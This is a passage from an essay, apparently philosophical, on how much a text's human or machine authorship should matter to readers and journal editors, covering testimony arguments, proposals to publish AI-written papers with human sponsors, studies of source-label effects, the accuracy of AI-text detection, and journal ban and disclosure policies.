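Dale Miller, another commenter, argues that a selective journal's review already supplies the evidence Schwitzgebel wants. In Miller's view, human authorship is useful information about an unpublished paper found online, but publication in *Ethics* is such a strong sign of quality that it hardly matters who wrote the paper. A commenter calling himself "Grumpy Logician" denies that publication makes authorship nearly irrelevant. He argues that papers vary a lot even in top journals, and that the author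 has usually thought about the topic far more than the referees have.

A similar calculation shows how both could be partly right. Suppose a journal accepts 90 per cent of sound papers and 5 per cent of unsound ones. If 60 per cent of a source's submissions are sound, a published paper from that source has a 96 per cent chance of being sound. If only 10 per cent are sound, the chance is 67 per cent. Review has narrowed the gap between the two sources from 50 percentage points to about 30. The gap would be smaller if the sources differed less to begin with. Miller makes this point when he replies that he would prefer a philosopher he respects, but sees less reason to prefer a human he has never heard of to an AI.

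Miller's reply also raises a problem for journals, because an editor who has just received a paper can't yet rely on a review, as readers can after publication. Schwitzgebel's argument may therefore justify putting less effort into machine-written submissions, but it is a weaker reason to reject one that referees have already found excellent.

### Whether readers want testimony

Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues that readers care about more than whether the words are right. Like Kubsch, he points out that nobody stakes a reputation on what a language model writes. Readers can also ask a human author what a claim means, request examples and find out which alternatives the author rejected. He therefore thinks publishing a language model's text as if a person had written it misleads readers about what they are getting. A chatbot's summary of what people generally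 say can also hide that several claims come from one witness.

He poses a dilemma for anyone who wants to post surprising machine-written text. If they haven't investigated its claims, they don't know enough to publish them. If they have, they could write something better themselves.

The second half of this dilemma seems too strong, because someone may investigate a claim thoroughly and still write badly, especially in a second language. Another commenter on the essay objects that posting only the prompt, as Benson-Tilsen suggests, can leave out a lot, because a long exchange with a model may contain context that a reader couldn't reproduce.

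A different commenter compares two imaginary posts. The first is a 2,000-digit counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if we keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The second is a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. If a computer can confirm the counterexample, it doesn't matter whether a language model found it. But if a language model wrote the veterans' accounts, the collection is worthless, however authentic it sounds.

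Bug reports fall somewhere between these. In *I want your own words*, the software developer seanmonstar (2026) asks people not to send him machine-written reports, partly because he can't tell whether the senders understood the problem well enough to answer his questions. He is torn, though, because the bug may be real and he wants to fix it. He can test the software to find out whether the bug exists, but he needs the sender to explain what they were doing when they found it.

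Some commenters object that language models do investigate and correct themselves, so it is wrong to say that there is no thinking behind their text. Benson-Tilsen thinks models lack the deeper processes that create new concepts. He adds that even if models have minds, a model's text isn't the testimony of the person who posts it. The second reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on what models are like. As one commenter points out, it applies equally to human ghostwriters, who caused less trouble because they cost much more.

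The testimony argument gives readers good reasons to want a responsible author, but it doesn't show that a machine-written argument is bad. It is strongest when the text relies on experiences or judgements that the reader can't check.

### Publishing excellent machine-written papers

In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that if AI can write an excellent philosophy paper, journals should strongly consider publishing it, because a journal's main purpose is to spread excellent philosophy. Suppose Bob wakes up to find that he has written a brilliant paper in his sleep, and the referees and editors accept it before reading his explanation of how he wrote it. Eva and colleagues think the journal should publish the paper, even if he had produced it by throwing his laptop down the stairs.

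Bob's case works because we are told the paper is excellent. Journals have to find out whether a paper is excellent, using referees who miss things. Someone who agrees about Bob can therefore still think a paper's origin should affect how carefully referees check it.

Eva and colleagues' proposal partly addresses this worry. They want every machine-written submission to have at least one human sponsor who checks the manuscript and its citations and vouches for it. Journals would also limit the number of such submissions, perhaps by allowing each philosopher to sponsor one a year or by requiring three sponsors for each paper. A sponsor who can lose credibility provides some of the accountability that Benson-Tilsen wants. But Schwitzgebel's warning about nodding along applies to sponsors too, so their approval may be weaker evidence than an author's.

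They answer the objection that an AI can't take responsibility for its work by saying that sponsors and editors can. They also point out that journals publish work by authors who are anonymous or dead. If Smith dies after a journal accepts his paper, the journal should still publish it. This shows that accountability at the time of publication isn't essential, but not that accountability is useless, since Smith still had a reputation to protect while he was writing.

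### Changing only the label

Researchers can test how much people respond to the source itself by keeping a text the same and changing who readers are told wrote it. In two experiments published in 2024, Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde showed about 2,300 people identical medical advice labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor using AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, even if it also mentioned a doctor.

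Labels don't always have this effect. In a 2025 study, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some messages were labeled as written by an AI, some as written by a human policy expert, and some had no label. The messages shifted people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels didn't significantly affect how far people changed their minds or how accurate they thought the messages were.

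Source labels can affect machine judges too. Also in 2025, Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale had four language models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 short texts on social, political and public health topics. The four models gave very similar ratings when the prompt didn't mention a source. When the prompt attributed the texts to Chinese people, all four gave lower agreement ratings, especially the one made by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

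A reader who responds to a label isn't necessarily prejudiced. Patients usually can't check medical advice, so they should consider where it comes from, and discounting AI advice is warranted if it is less reliable. Discounting advice from doctors who use AI would be warranted only if using it made their advice worse, and the experiment gave participants no evidence of that. It is also hard to tell whether Gallegos and colleagues' participants were fair or careless, since they may have judged the messages on their content, thought AI and experts were equally reliable, or ignored something they should have considered.

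The effect in Germani and Spitale's study is much harder to defend. An author's nationality may be relevant to an eyewitness report of events in that country, but it has almost no bearing on whether an argument is sound. The study also measured agreement with a text rather than judgement of its reasoning, so it can't show how much the label would change a model's verdict on an inference. Anyone who uses a machine judge can avoid the problem by leaving the author out of the prompt.

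In the fallible-reader calculation, readers should count the source only once, as the share of its arguments that are sound. A reader who is told that a machine wrote the text may see flaws in steps they would otherwise have accepted, then lower their confidence again because of the source. Human readers can prevent this double counting by rating the text before they look at the author's name. Daily Nous similarly suggests that referees who begin to suspect AI stop refereeing and write to the editor, since the suspicion may unfairly affect their assessment.

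### Whether readers can tell who wrote a text

Readers can consider a text's source only if they know it, and many machine-written texts carry no label. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to distinguish AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. Of 24 results for text, only two were clearly better than guessing. For texts used to judge an author's competence, such as application statements and academic manuscripts, average accuracy was 58 per cent. In one study, experienced surgeons identified the origin of full-length manuscripts in their own field only 54 per cent of the time. Evaluators often thought the machine-written documents were better than the human ones.

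Some people may be better at this than the review's count suggests. Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of raters, not the number of texts, so two raters who identified machine-written application statements with 97 and 99 per cent accuracy don't count as clearly better than chance. A warning may also help. In a small study of text conversations, people who had been warned that their partner might be a chatbot were 85 per cent accurate, compared with 52 per cent for those who hadn't.

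Knowing what to look for can make machine-written text much easier to recognise. For *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas had four models write new introductions to 76 published linguistics papers. A human reader distinguished these from the originals in 90 per cent of blind judgements, relying almost entirely on how the introductions were organised. The machine versions were more uniform. Of the introductions that GPT-5.5 wrote without special guidance, 57 per cent contained the same three-step sequence: a claim that the topic was important, general statements about it and a review of earlier research. The most common three-step sequence in the human introductions appeared in only 25 per cent of them. But the study covered one kind of text in one field, and someone could ask a model to vary the order.

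We can put these accuracies into the earlier calculation. Suppose half of the texts come from people, whose arguments are sound 60 per cent of the time, and half from machines, whose arguments are sound 10 per cent of the time. The reader accepts an argument and guesses who wrote it. If sound and unsound texts from the same source look equally machine-written, these are the probabilities that the argument is sound:

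| | Guesses are 58% accurate | Guesses are 90% accurate | Source is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human author | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Machine author | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Without any guess about the author, the probability would be 0.55. So even if human and machine arguments differ greatly in quality, an ordinary reader's hunch about who wrote one should barely change their confidence.

Detection software might do better, but reports conflict. According to the University of Florida (2026), the computer scientist Patrick Traynor and his co-authors found that current detectors are neither effective nor robust. In August, Nature's *AI-detection tools have made huge leaps forward* (2026) described a new kind of software that promises impressive accuracy. Both reports could be right about different tools. The University of Kentucky also notes that detectors' effectiveness changes as companies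 release and update language models.

Texts that a person and a model wrote together are particularly hard for detectors to judge. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports on a study that ran 81 essays through the detector Turnitin. The study suggests that such tools may overstate light use of AI and understate heavy use. Detectors also generally don't explain their verdicts, as *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* points out, so an accused author has little to respond to. The Reuters Institute describes writers who now add typos on purpose to look human.

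### What this means for bans

A journal can ban machine-written papers fairly only if it can identify them accurately. Suppose 200 of its 1,000 submissions are machine-written, and its editors judge both kinds correctly 58 per cent of the time. They will flag 116 of the machine-written papers and 336 of the human ones. About three in four accusations will be false, so enforcing the ban this way would be reckless. With a detector that was right 99 per cent of the time for both kinds, the editors would flag 198 machine-written papers and eight human ones.

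Eli Alshanetsky, a philosopher who agrees with Schwitzgebel about the value of expert prose, opposes making human authorship a formal requirement because there is no public way to verify it. He expects that editors would rely on pledges and their own sense of what sounds human. Authors would then need either an established reputation or a style that the editors recognise, which would undermine anonymous review. Verification is already a problem. One professor told Daily Nous that after about 20 minutes with a submission he was convinced it was mostly or entirely AI-written, but the editor was not.

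Another commenter replies that a ban can still work in obvious cases and discourage some people from submitting machine-written papers. It can also protect people's time. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* reopened to submissions after trouble with AI-written stories, and says it has an adequate way of separating them from human ones. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, caution that nobody knows how well or for how long this will keep working.

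Asking authors to disclose their use of AI seems gentler, but few disclose it. A commenter on Daily Nous cites a study by He and Bu in which only 76 of 75,000 papers disclosed AI assistance. *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?* makes the same complaint about reviewers, arguing that people treat "mandatory to disclose" as "suggested to disclose". If journals reject papers whose authors disclose AI use, the penalty falls mostly on honest authors, and readers can infer very little from the absence of a disclosure.

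Some policies don't depend on knowing who wrote the text. The computer science conference STOC has capped submissions, dropped anonymity and required authors to explain their papers on video. The cap applies whether or not authors use AI. The video gives referees some evidence that a named person understands the argument and can be asked about it, though it doesn't prove that this person wrote the paper.
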